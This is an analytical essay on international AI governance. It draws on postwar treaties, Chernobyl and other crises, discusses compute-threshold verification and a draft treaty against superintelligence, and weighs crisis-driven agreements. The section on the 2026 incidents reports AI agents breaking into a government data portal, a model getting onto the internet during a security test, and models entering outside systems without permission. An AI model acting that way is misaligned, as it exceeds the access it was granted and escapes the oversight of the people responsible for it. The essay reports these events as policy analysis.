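Many sceptics of the nuclear comparison argue that governments agreed about the danger of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima but do not agree about AI, an objection Hatz found in several of the works she reviewed. Governments began talks within months of Hiroshima, but they never agreed on control. The UN Charter was completed before the bombing, and the shared catastrophe that led to it was the second world war in a generation.

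States have also cooperated on serious dangers without a war. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites cooperation on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, as well as treaties on cybercrime and ocean conservation agreed in the past two years. It suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring rivals together. Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the same argument and supports a proposed global compact on extreme AI risk, under which states would agree on definitions of such risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together.

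Some evidence suggests that perceptions are converging. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the report behind the compact finds that the United States, China, the European Union, India and others increasingly manage extreme risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, in complementary ways. But similar national policies are only a start, since countries can adopt them without accepting any duty to one another.

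The former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argues that uncontrollable AI serves no state's interests, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban on superintelligence. The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A government can agree that uncontrollable AI would be a disaster and still believe that its own companies will be able to control what they build. If it also fears a rival with controllable superintelligence, it may decide that racing is safer than stopping.

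The record therefore shows that states can reach agreements without a shared catastrophe. It gives less reason to expect agreements that restrain the strongest states, since most of those reached without a great war required little of them. The ozone treaty is an exception, because the United States phased out chemicals that its own companies sold. But those companies expected to sell substitutes, and a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may be politically feasible only in a crisis.

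### Rivals who do not trust each other

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) accepts that neither the United States nor China will slow down if it thinks the other is continuing in secret. Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. She argues that the two countries can disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI, and need to agree only on which catastrophes to prevent, such as AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon.

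They would negotiate when to slow or pause AI development, rather than how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards were improving, developers would slow or pause specified work. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, to deter it.

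The postwar cases support her on trust. Japan, Britain and the United States distrusted one another in 1922, and the superpowers had come close to nuclear war six years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The formula for going first in the Baruch Plan helps to show why monitoring can replace trust. A government that thought being cheated would be four times as bad as the agreement would be good had to be more than 80 per cent confident in its rival. Suppose monitoring catches cheating early nine times out of ten, and that early discovery cuts the loss to a fifth of the gain *G*. The expected loss from being cheated then falls from 4*G* to

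*0.1 × 4G + 0.9 × 0.2G = 0.58G*

and the confidence needed falls to 0.58/1.58, or about 37 per cent.

A harder problem for the proposal is deciding when to pause AI development. When the High Authority asked to declare a "manifest crisis" in coal in 1959, the governments refused, although they had agreed to the procedure before they knew whom it would hurt. AI companies and their governments would know whose project a pause would stop. An automatic trigger would avoid a fresh vote, but governments would want to set the threshold high, especially if a warning sign had already appeared. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already citing faster AI-assisted research when he called for "pacing the frontier".

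Trust may also matter more for helping a rival than for restraining one. Hatz describes a study by Ding (2024) of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology required closer technical work and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The United States and China could therefore probably agree to warn each other, or to stop the same kind of training run, long before they could work together to make a model safe.

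### Whether the companies must consent

Private companies own most frontier AI. *The AI power paradox*, a 2023 essay co-written by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, argues that this makes them geopolitical actors, and that technology companies now have the kind of power in their own domains that once belonged only to states. If so, an agreement that only governments sign might not control the people who build the technology.

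This overstates the companies' independence. Data centres stand on some country's territory and need its electricity, and a government can fine a company, cut off its chips or stop it selling a model abroad. The High Authority regulated private coal and steel companies, and aviation rules bind private airlines. Backovsky and Bryson note that the Allies also made Germany and Japan adopt competition laws after the war. The stated reason was that a company that grows too large either takes over the government or is taken over by it, and that both lead to autocracy.

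But companies can influence a treaty without signing it. Business opposition helped defeat the trade charter, and AI companies have more money at stake and know more about the subject than the officials who would regulate them. Monnet could leave steelmakers out of his planning because his staff understood steel well enough to write the rules, but few governments understand frontier AI that well.

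The details of an agreement could affect how hard companies fight it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. Companies could keep earning money from their existing models, though investors who paid for much larger data centres in the hope of better models would still lose heavily.

Company support would create a different problem. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks governments should take Anthropic's warnings seriously, but not let them become a cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with China. Soviet officials suspected the Baruch Plan of protecting an American monopoly, and Chinese officials could easily suspect the same of a pause that American companies helped to design. Governments do not legally need the companies' consent, but they need their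 expertise, and any agreement has to survive the companies' lobbying without appearing to serve only their commercial interests.

### What inspectors could confirm

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Inspections were useful because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations.

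Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year, and five were secret tests. If inspectors chose three sites at random, they would have a 28 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. Seven inspections would raise the chance to 55 per cent, which would have been a real improvement but not certainty. The treaty that the two governments signed that year left out underground tests, and both countries went on testing underground.

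Daley applies this to an imaginary agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain amount of compute. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give warning without capping anyone's progress, so each side would have to concede less than under a limit.

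Even this would be difficult because, according to Daley, solving one verification problem can make another worse. Detailed records would help a rival check the size of a training run, but they might also reveal how the developer trains its models. If companies supplied less detail, domestic opponents of the agreement could use the added doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Better analysis by AI would not solve this problem, because it would help inspectors infer secrets as well as catch violations.

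Hatz reports a more hopeful view from Baker (2023), who studied nuclear verification. Baker thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early. Counting chips and checking large declared training runs may well be possible, but nobody has a comparable method for confirming that a laboratory has stopped seeking more efficient algorithms, or that a human really considered a military decision.

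In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, governments limited activities they could observe, and some of the competition moved to cruisers and underground tests. An agreement on large training runs would probably similarly encourage developers to do more with less compute. It could still be worth having, as both earlier treaties were, if governments treated it as a way to gain time.

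Technical feasibility also does not give the leading country a reason to take part. Daley notes that warning appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. An American official would see little reason to share information about American training runs if they agreed with Scott Bessent that Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and also expected the first country with superintelligence to stay ahead for good.

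### Treaties and the pace of AI

The earlier schemes typically took four years. At the rate of progress that the UN's scientific panel reported in July, the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete would double seven to twelve times in that period, making the tasks roughly 100 to 4,000 times as long. Delegates who began work on a treaty today would therefore be writing rules for technology that they would find very hard to foresee.

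The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2024 that treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It expected progress to come first from nonbinding agreements and norms, which existing and new organizations could gradually adopt. Developments since then mostly support this view.

But treaties do not have to contain all the rules. An AI treaty could create a body that sets the compute threshold and lowers it as methods improve, much as the aviation agency updates its technical standards without new ratifications. Another option is a framework convention, which settles general aims and procedures first and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes starting one with a core group of countries, with the aim of universal membership. States did something similar to protect the ozone layer, agreeing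 on a general convention in 1985 and on limits two years later.

Both methods save time only if governments are willing to delegate or to keep negotiating. Governments have delegated decisions about pilots' licences much more readily than decisions about the wartime use of their armies. Setting an AI threshold that could stop a country's leading laboratory would be closer to the military decisions.

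New agencies also need time to become competent. The International Atomic Energy Agency was able to take on inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had existed for more than twelve years. Backovsky and Bryson conclude that governments should create an AI agency as soon as possible, before they agree on what it should enforce. This is probably the best answer to the problem of speed, because governments could staff the agency and develop its tests while still arguing about limits. But an agency founded without a clear job can lose focus.

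France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 after three years of planning. Bryson served as one of its experts. According to Backovsky and Bryson, the first Trump administration insisted on a clause that stopped the partnership from developing norms or policy. The partnership's steering committee interpreted the clause so broadly that the experts could not study AI governance at all. By 2023 the partnership had 29 members, and its experts were choosing their own projects with little idea of what governments wanted to know.

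### A better bargain for poorer states?

Most colonized peoples had no delegation at the 1945 San Francisco conference, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later let five countries keep nuclear weapons that its other members had to forgo. Hatz notes that a proposed club of advanced states to control AI chips could likewise widen the gap between countries that have the technology and those that do not.

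Poorer states now have more formal power. Former colonies have a majority in the UN General Assembly, and they helped to approve the scientific panel over American opposition. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for better access to AI for the billions of people who lack it, according to Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). But the Assembly cannot make anyone share chips or models, and decisions about frontier AI are likely to come from smaller groups. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain should use its G20 presidency to seek safeguards against losing control of AI, and that it will need the support of the United States and China. The G20 includes India, Brazil and South Africa, but most poor countries have no seat of their own.

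Some proposals would reward countries for accepting limits. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace," O'Keefe's 2024 adaptation of Eisenhower's idea. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. The disappointing history of Eisenhower's uranium bank suggests that poorer states should ask for specific amounts of computing power by specific dates before accepting such restrictions.

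At the moment poorer states also have a choice of suppliers. China and the United States are both recruiting partners, which gives a country with minerals, cheap electricity or a useful vote more bargaining power than it would have had in 1944, when only the United States could supply dollars on a large scale. An agreement between China and the United States could reduce that advantage. According to GCSP's *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), the two were apparently exploring ways to keep malicious users away from the most advanced models. Such an agreement might well make everyone safer, but it would also resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which two rivals found it easier to agree on limits for others than for themselves.

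A new order for governing AI could give poorer states better terms than they got in 1945, but probably only if they secured those terms before the leading powers agreed among themselves.

### One agency or several

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

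Both examples help their case. In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox. It later donated much of the vaccine, an American doctor led the decisive phase, and the disease was gone by 1980. The organization that Üzümcü led inspects private chemical plants and has confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members declared. Neither success followed a great-power war. But governments see frontier AI as a source of strategic and military advantage, whereas vaccinating people against smallpox gave neither superpower an advantage over the other, and most armies had come to see chemical weapons as having limited military value.

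The Elders, a group of former leaders that Robinson then chaired, had earlier asked for a new global system modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors. After the Seoul summit in 2024, Robinson also called for binding rules agreed by all countries, arguing that companies were making too many of the decisions with few checks (The Elders). Backovsky and Bryson want a central agency too. They admire the International Atomic Energy Agency for combining technical skill with political authority, and for its independence in 2003, when its head contradicted the American case for war in Iraq.

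The Carnegie Endowment instead expects a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions. AI raises many different problems, so one body could study the science while another dealt with military uses. Membership could vary by subject and might include companies. Governments could also make progress without waiting for a treaty. Climate policy already works roughly this way, with UN treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, separate funds and coalitions of cities.

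The arrangement also has serious weaknesses. Because nobody is in charge, some problems may get several committees and others none, and governments can move to whichever forum suits them or set up a rival one. The Carnegie Endowment warns that disagreement among the major powers can badly fragment the rules, as it did in cyberspace. China and the United States have since formed separate groups for AI, which suggests that the warning was justified. Chatham House finds that no international body has yet made substantial progress on AI governance, and that most have no means of enforcement.

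The founders of the postwar order divided the work among several bodies, though people who want a single AI agency sometimes cite that order as a model. Monetary matters went to the International Monetary Fund, aviation to its own agency and security to the UN, while tariffs ended up under a separate agreement. Unlike today's AI bodies, most of these had a definite subject and some power over it. Shouqing Zhu, an adviser at a UN environment programme, argues in Eco-Business' *Can the world build institutions fast enough to govern AI?* that common rules can coexist with different national systems, as they do in finance. That seems right for most uses of AI, from medical software to children's safety.

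A limit on frontier training would be harder to divide among separate institutions. If one group of countries allowed what another prohibited, developers would have a reason to build where the rules were weakest. The two governments with most of the computing power would need to accept the same limit and the same way of checking compliance, even if separate institutions handled everything else.

### How much twelve cases can tell us

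Twelve cases are a small sample, and they are not fully independent because some of the same people took part in several of them. Jan Smuts helped to shape both the League and the UN, Adolf Berle worked on the UN and led the American delegation on aviation, and Vyacheslav Molotov was the Soviet foreign minister during the negotiations on the UN, the Baruch Plan and the first talks on the atomic agency. Most of the cases also took place under American predominance and during the Cold War. If that setting explains the results, the nine successes and three failures are weaker evidence than twelve independent cases would be.

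The choice of cases creates another bias. People remember the International Monetary Fund because it survived, and few remember the many small bodies from the same years that soon disappeared. Including well-known failures helps, but other proposals may have failed so early that they left little trace. Zhu's claim that major new technologies eventually require new institutions has a similar weakness, because technologies that led to institutions are easier to list than those that didn't. The claim is also hard to test, since "eventually" allows for any delay.

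We also cannot rerun history to find out whether Stalin would have accepted a plan in which the United States stopped making bombs first, or whether Congress would have approved the trade charter in 1945. Hatz reports that scholars who study the nuclear comparison raise the same problems, and recommends caution about strong conclusions.

Hatz still thinks comparisons can be useful. She reviewed 43 English-language works that use nuclear history or theory to give advice about AI, which she found by searching academic databases and the web. They cover the early development of a powerful technology, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics often dismiss such work because AI is software, has thousands of uses and comes mostly from private companies. Her central finding is that many of the works do not depend on the two technologies being alike, because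 they use the nuclear case in three other ways.

This history can supply concepts for governing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that a country might hold back from seeking a dominant AI because its rivals could sabotage the project. It can also provide warnings. Ord studied the leaks from the wartime bomb project and concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. Finally, it can widen the range of options that people take seriously. Officials once considered handing the world's uranium to an international authority, so a similar proposal for computing power is at least worth discussing.

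The postwar comparison supports all three uses, but it is strongest as a source of warnings, because one clear failure is enough to show that something can go wrong. Anyone planning an AI treaty should ask who has to take a risk first, and whether the proposing country's own legislature will approve the treaty. The concepts are also useful if people check them against the facts about AI. A veto, a threshold for entry into force and a safeguards inspection are precise ideas that officials can apply or reject.

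The record also gives some support to bolder options. Seven years after the war, France put its coal and steel under a common authority with Germany, which shows that a government can share control of an important industry with a former enemy. But we can't work out from this example, or from any count of postwar treaties, how likely the United States and China are to do the same.

Some parts of the postwar institutions may transfer to AI, such as joint accident investigations or standards that an agency can update without new ratifications, but the comparison is weakest as a source of complete templates. Whether each part would work depends on how people build, sell and copy AI, so officials would have to test it on AI before relying on it.

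## Could an AI crisis do what a war did?

Governments have not opened negotiations on any limit for frontier AI, and Chatham House, a research institute in London, doubts that better-designed summits would change this. In a March 2026 paper, it argues that the main players want different things. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has little reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models and training processes. Many developing countries care more about access to AI than about restricting it. Chatham House concludes that rapid progress may be possible only after an AI crisis, such as a freeze in financial markets, a deadly mistake by an autonomous weapon or the loss of control over a model. Any agreement that followed would depend heavily on what governments had prepared beforehand.

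Chatham House's argument is the critical-juncture explanation of 1945 with a crisis in place of the war. But a crisis, unlike a great war, rarely leaves one state far stronger than the rest. The United States and China would probably still be competing for the lead after an AI disaster. Anyone who agrees with Gilpin that rules need a clearly dominant state should therefore expect less from a crisis than Chatham House does.

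### How a crisis changes the decision

In ordinary times, a government that does nothing about a risk may not face the consequences for years, while one that seeks an agreement immediately faces industry lobbying and has to make concessions to rivals. A crisis makes inaction politically damaging right away, because voters can see the harm and ask who allowed it.

A crisis also leaves less time to decide. A finance minister who must act before the markets open on Monday cannot consult for a year. Ministries and industries that could normally hold up a decision become less willing to do so, because they don't want to be blamed for the delay, and authority passes temporarily to a few officials and experts. But according to Chatham House, these opportunities to act close as attention moves on and the affected interests regroup.

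Agreement is easier if officials already have a draft agreement and an organization that can carry it out, because they have less to negotiate. A smaller crisis might then be enough to bring about an agreement, which is a better reason to prepare than the hope of exploiting a large one.

### Banks, ransomware and a pandemic

Of the three crises Chatham House compares, the financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the most international change. G20 leaders first met in November 2008, two months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In April 2009 they turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system. New international bank rules, known as Basel III, followed in 2010.

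Those rules made banks rely less on borrowed money. A bank with $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets previously needed at least $2 billion of capital from ordinary shares and retained profits. Under Basel III it needs $7 billion, including a buffer of $2.5 billion that it can run down in bad times. Regulators also began scoring the largest banks on their importance to the financial system. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements, so no committee has to decide during a panic whether to act.

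Chatham House attributes this result to four conditions. The losses hit all the major economies at once, officials understood how the panic spread, the necessary institutions already existed, and a few of them had the authority to act. Poorer countries that suffered from the crisis had little say in the new rules.

WannaCry was a program that locked computer files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel operations. A security researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web domain the program was checking for. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, and the incident helped governments clarify that hospitals should be off limits. But it produced hardly any new international rules, because no international institution was responsible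 for handling such attacks or had a procedure ready for one.

COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three. The official count exceeds 7 million deaths, and Chatham House cites estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, but it could not make governments follow its advice. Governments competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from. The organization's members did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until May 2025, and the agreement's commitments on sharing vaccines fairly are not binding.

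The scale of a disaster evidently does not determine how much governments agree on. Three cases are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most, particularly since the financial crisis met all of them. Bank regulation was also easier to agree on than frontier AI in one respect, because safer banks gave no country a military advantage. A government that tightened its rules was therefore not risking its security if a rival cheated.

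### Five months after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident is a closer test because it involved a dangerous technology and rival superpowers. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing to other countries until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. A week later, G7 leaders called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, and by mid-May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had also asked for an early warning system.

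Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July and drafted two conventions by mid-August. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted both on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October 1986, and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency on 26 February 1987. Each needed the consent of only three states to take effect. No treaty among the postwar cases went from first proposal to entry into force so quickly.

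The experts could work from voluntary guidelines that the Agency had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The conventions turned much of the guidelines' content into law, which supports Chatham House's view that crises activate what already exists.

The conventions asked for little, however. Under the first, a state that has an accident likely to spread significant radiation across a border must promptly tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Under the second, a state that is asked for help must promptly say whether it can give any, but it does not have to give it. Neither convention required anyone to make a reactor safer or shut one down. A separate convention on the safety of nuclear power plants came only in 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing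 one another's reports.

Countries readily accepted a duty to warn because it required nothing of them until an accident happened, and each expected to benefit from its neighbours' warnings. The same reasoning could support an early treaty on AI incidents, but it would be a poor guide to how governments would treat a limit on training, which would restrict the leading countries every day.

### The incidents of 2026

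In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Sweden's instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl two days after the accident, without Soviet help, but Australia had no comparable instrument for detecting a rogue agent.

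Other companies had similar trouble. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a Meta model got onto the internet during a security test because an outside contractor had set up the test wrongly, and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

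OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Amodei also announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic that September.

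On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

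President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, though it states that laws might eventually be sensible. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The first real evidence about the accord will be who the auditors are and what the companies let them see.

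### Did the incidents cause the agreements?

The link between incident and response is clearest inside OpenAI, which says the September pause came directly after a model gained unplanned access to the internet. The best evidence for a similar link in the accord is its wording, under which companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of just this kind. Mascellino makes this connection, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. These are reporters' judgements, but they are well founded.

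Trump's public statements, however, suggest that he did not take the danger seriously. Three days before the signing, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The incidents may have persuaded the White House only that it needed to show some response. The accord is consistent with this, since it asks companies to police themselves.

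The evidence on the US-China incident channel is weaker. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start talks on AI, before companies disclosed most of the incidents, so those disclosures cannot explain why the talks were agreed, though they could explain why the talks turned to incidents. On 20 September, when Bessent announced the American proposal for a channel, he spoke of "common threats" and the need for more transparency between the two leading AI powers, but ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) records no mention of a particular incident.

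Two weeks later, Bessent was more specific in an interview reported by Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. He said that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped China realize how powerful the technology was. He also said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and the use of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. His account is the best evidence of a causal link, but he is an American official describing Chinese thinking, and he wanted credit for the proposal.

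ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) adds that warnings from company leaders, and OpenAI's call for secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure, helped create the conditions for the September summit. The incidents may therefore have influenced diplomacy through the companies. Public pressure was also growing. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

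The events of 2026 look like a small version of what Chatham House describes. The incidents did limited visible harm, and the responses were quick, voluntary and mostly about monitoring and warning. The incidents did not soften American opposition to global rules, which Trump rejected again in November. Supporters of the crisis argument can say that the shock was too small. They may be right, but this makes the argument hard to test, because any crisis that fails to produce a treaty can be called too small.

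### What governments could prepare

Chatham House's main recommendation is to draft agreements before they are needed. Its example is a 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty, under which countries are phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. A US-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it. This shows that having a text ready saves time, though no sudden disaster prompted the agreement.

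A draft agreement on AI would need its scope, main duties and method of enforcement settled in advance. The rest should be written in modules, so that officials could use one part after a cyberattack and another after a weapons accident. Governments would also agree on "red lines", such as AI that helps someone design a biological weapon. Crossing one would trigger a procedure they had already accepted, perhaps a duty to report the threat to other governments.

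Somebody then has to judge whether a line has been crossed. Chatham House would give this work to the national AI safety and security institutes, which already test models and have agreements with developers. Most only advise at present and would need a formal role in emergencies, more money, and staff close to political leaders. Governments would also need legal powers to demand data quickly or temporarily limit a system, subject to review by courts and legislatures. Allied countries could share teams of experts, as cybersecurity agencies do.

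Suppose an AI agent begins shutting down power stations in several countries. Under these arrangements, the institute in the developer's country would get the agent's records from the company and confirm the cause. That country's government could then use the agreed trigger to order the company to suspend the model, while a shared team helped the other countries remove the agent. Without these arrangements, the governments would first have to work out whom to call, whether the company was obliged to answer and whether a foreign army was behind the attack.

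In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) emphasise both regular contact between rivals and a line for emergencies. Officials who know each other are more likely to believe a warning, and a channel that nobody has used may fail the first time it is needed. Chatham House also recommends practising with simulated crises.

### A treaty text on the shelf

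The 2025 draft agreement against superintelligence shows what a text prepared in advance might contain. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that expects superintelligence to end in disaster if it is built with methods similar to today's. They accept that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the agreement, but want world leaders to have measures ready to negotiate when that changes.

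The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
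| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would keep the list of approved training methods and could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. Other states would join without a vote on the council, though the council could add members. This is close to what the great powers arranged at Dumbarton Oaks, but with two powers instead of four.

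Verification starts with finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace sales, watch electricity use and follow up on reports from whistleblowers. Owners could keep their chips, but any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored building. Inspectors would stay there until the chips could reliably report how people were using them.

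The limit is as low as 16 chips so that a secret training run would be very slow. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could take less than seven months to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today. Inspectors would therefore also interview researchers to check that they were obeying the draft's restrictions on research.

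A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could take "protective actions" against it. The draft cannot remove the danger of carrying out a threat of force against a nuclear-armed state.

Scher and colleagues also describe six stages by which governments might get there.

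1. The United States and China would issue a joint declaration, promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks, and begin research on verification.
2. They would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They would negotiate the limits and test the inspections.
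4. The agreement would take effect.
5. Researchers would use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. Governments would allow it to be built, with safeguards.

The incident channel announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not announced the first stage's promise on cyberattacks or the second stage's exchange of reports. The stages have no dates. The third is the hardest, where the two countries would go beyond sharing information and start giving things up.

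The text is only partly ready by Chatham House's standard. It has detailed duties and thresholds, but no government has agreed to them, and it leaves details such as the exact definition of an AI chip to annexes that nobody has written. The UN's founders, by contrast, arrived in San Francisco with a draft that four governments had negotiated. The superintelligence draft would also be of little use after a crisis of a different kind. If AI trading systems froze the banks, finance ministers would want rules for trading systems and would probably not consider a ban on large training runs.

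### Rules written in a hurry

The fastest binding rules of recent decades came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seventeen days later, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to freeze terrorists' assets and make financing terrorism a crime. The resolution was binding without ratification, but it did not define terrorism, and some governments used the resulting laws against peaceful opponents. The Council could act just as quickly on AI if the United States and China agreed, but it could again leave a key term undefined and so make the rules easier to abuse.

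Governments might also use a crisis to gain powers they already wanted. Rules made to stop dangerous agents could give officials access to private messages, and people would have little time to object. Chatham House acknowledges that past crises often produced rules, but not reliably good ones, and that countries left out of the negotiations have the results imposed on them.

The companies would have an advantage too, because they hold most of the evidence about what went wrong. The six large companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards. That is a sensible use of their knowledge, but they may choose standards that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Drafting in advance is the best protection against these risks, since legislatures and outside experts can read a draft before anyone panics. Legislatures can also give emergency powers an expiry date.

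Blame could prevent agreement. COVID-19 led to an argument about China's responsibility, and an AI disaster would often be easy to blame on someone, such as the company whose model caused it. If an American AI agent did serious damage in China, Beijing might see it as negligence or an attack, even if Washington saw it as an accident. Agreement was easier in the 2008 financial crisis because American and European banks failed together.

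### If the first disaster is too large

The deeper objection is that the first AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to respond. After Chernobyl, Soviet workers could bury the reactor, and governments had years to study the accident. If a superintelligence escaped human control, people might not get a second chance. Scher and colleagues therefore want limits in place before anyone trains such a system, and they point out that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities.

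Waiting also makes the eventual rules more intrusive. Until a dangerous model exists, inspectors need to monitor only training. After that, they would also have to control how people use every copy of it. By then, more countries will have large stocks of chips, perhaps some at secret sites. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company could catch up within about six months of an American pause. Any government that paused alone after a crisis would therefore face pressure to resume soon.

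A useful crisis would therefore have to be large enough to change what governments want and small enough to leave them time to act. An AI disaster such as a cyberattack that cut off power to several countries for a week might fall in that range. But nobody can choose the size in advance, and a run of small incidents might get people used to them, the opposite of what Chatham House expects.

Chatham House does not recommend waiting for a disaster, and much of its list overlaps with what Scher and colleagues want governments to do today. Both want direct lines between officials, confidential reporting by companies to governments, and research on chips that can show how people are using them. None of these requires the United States or China to stop training a model.
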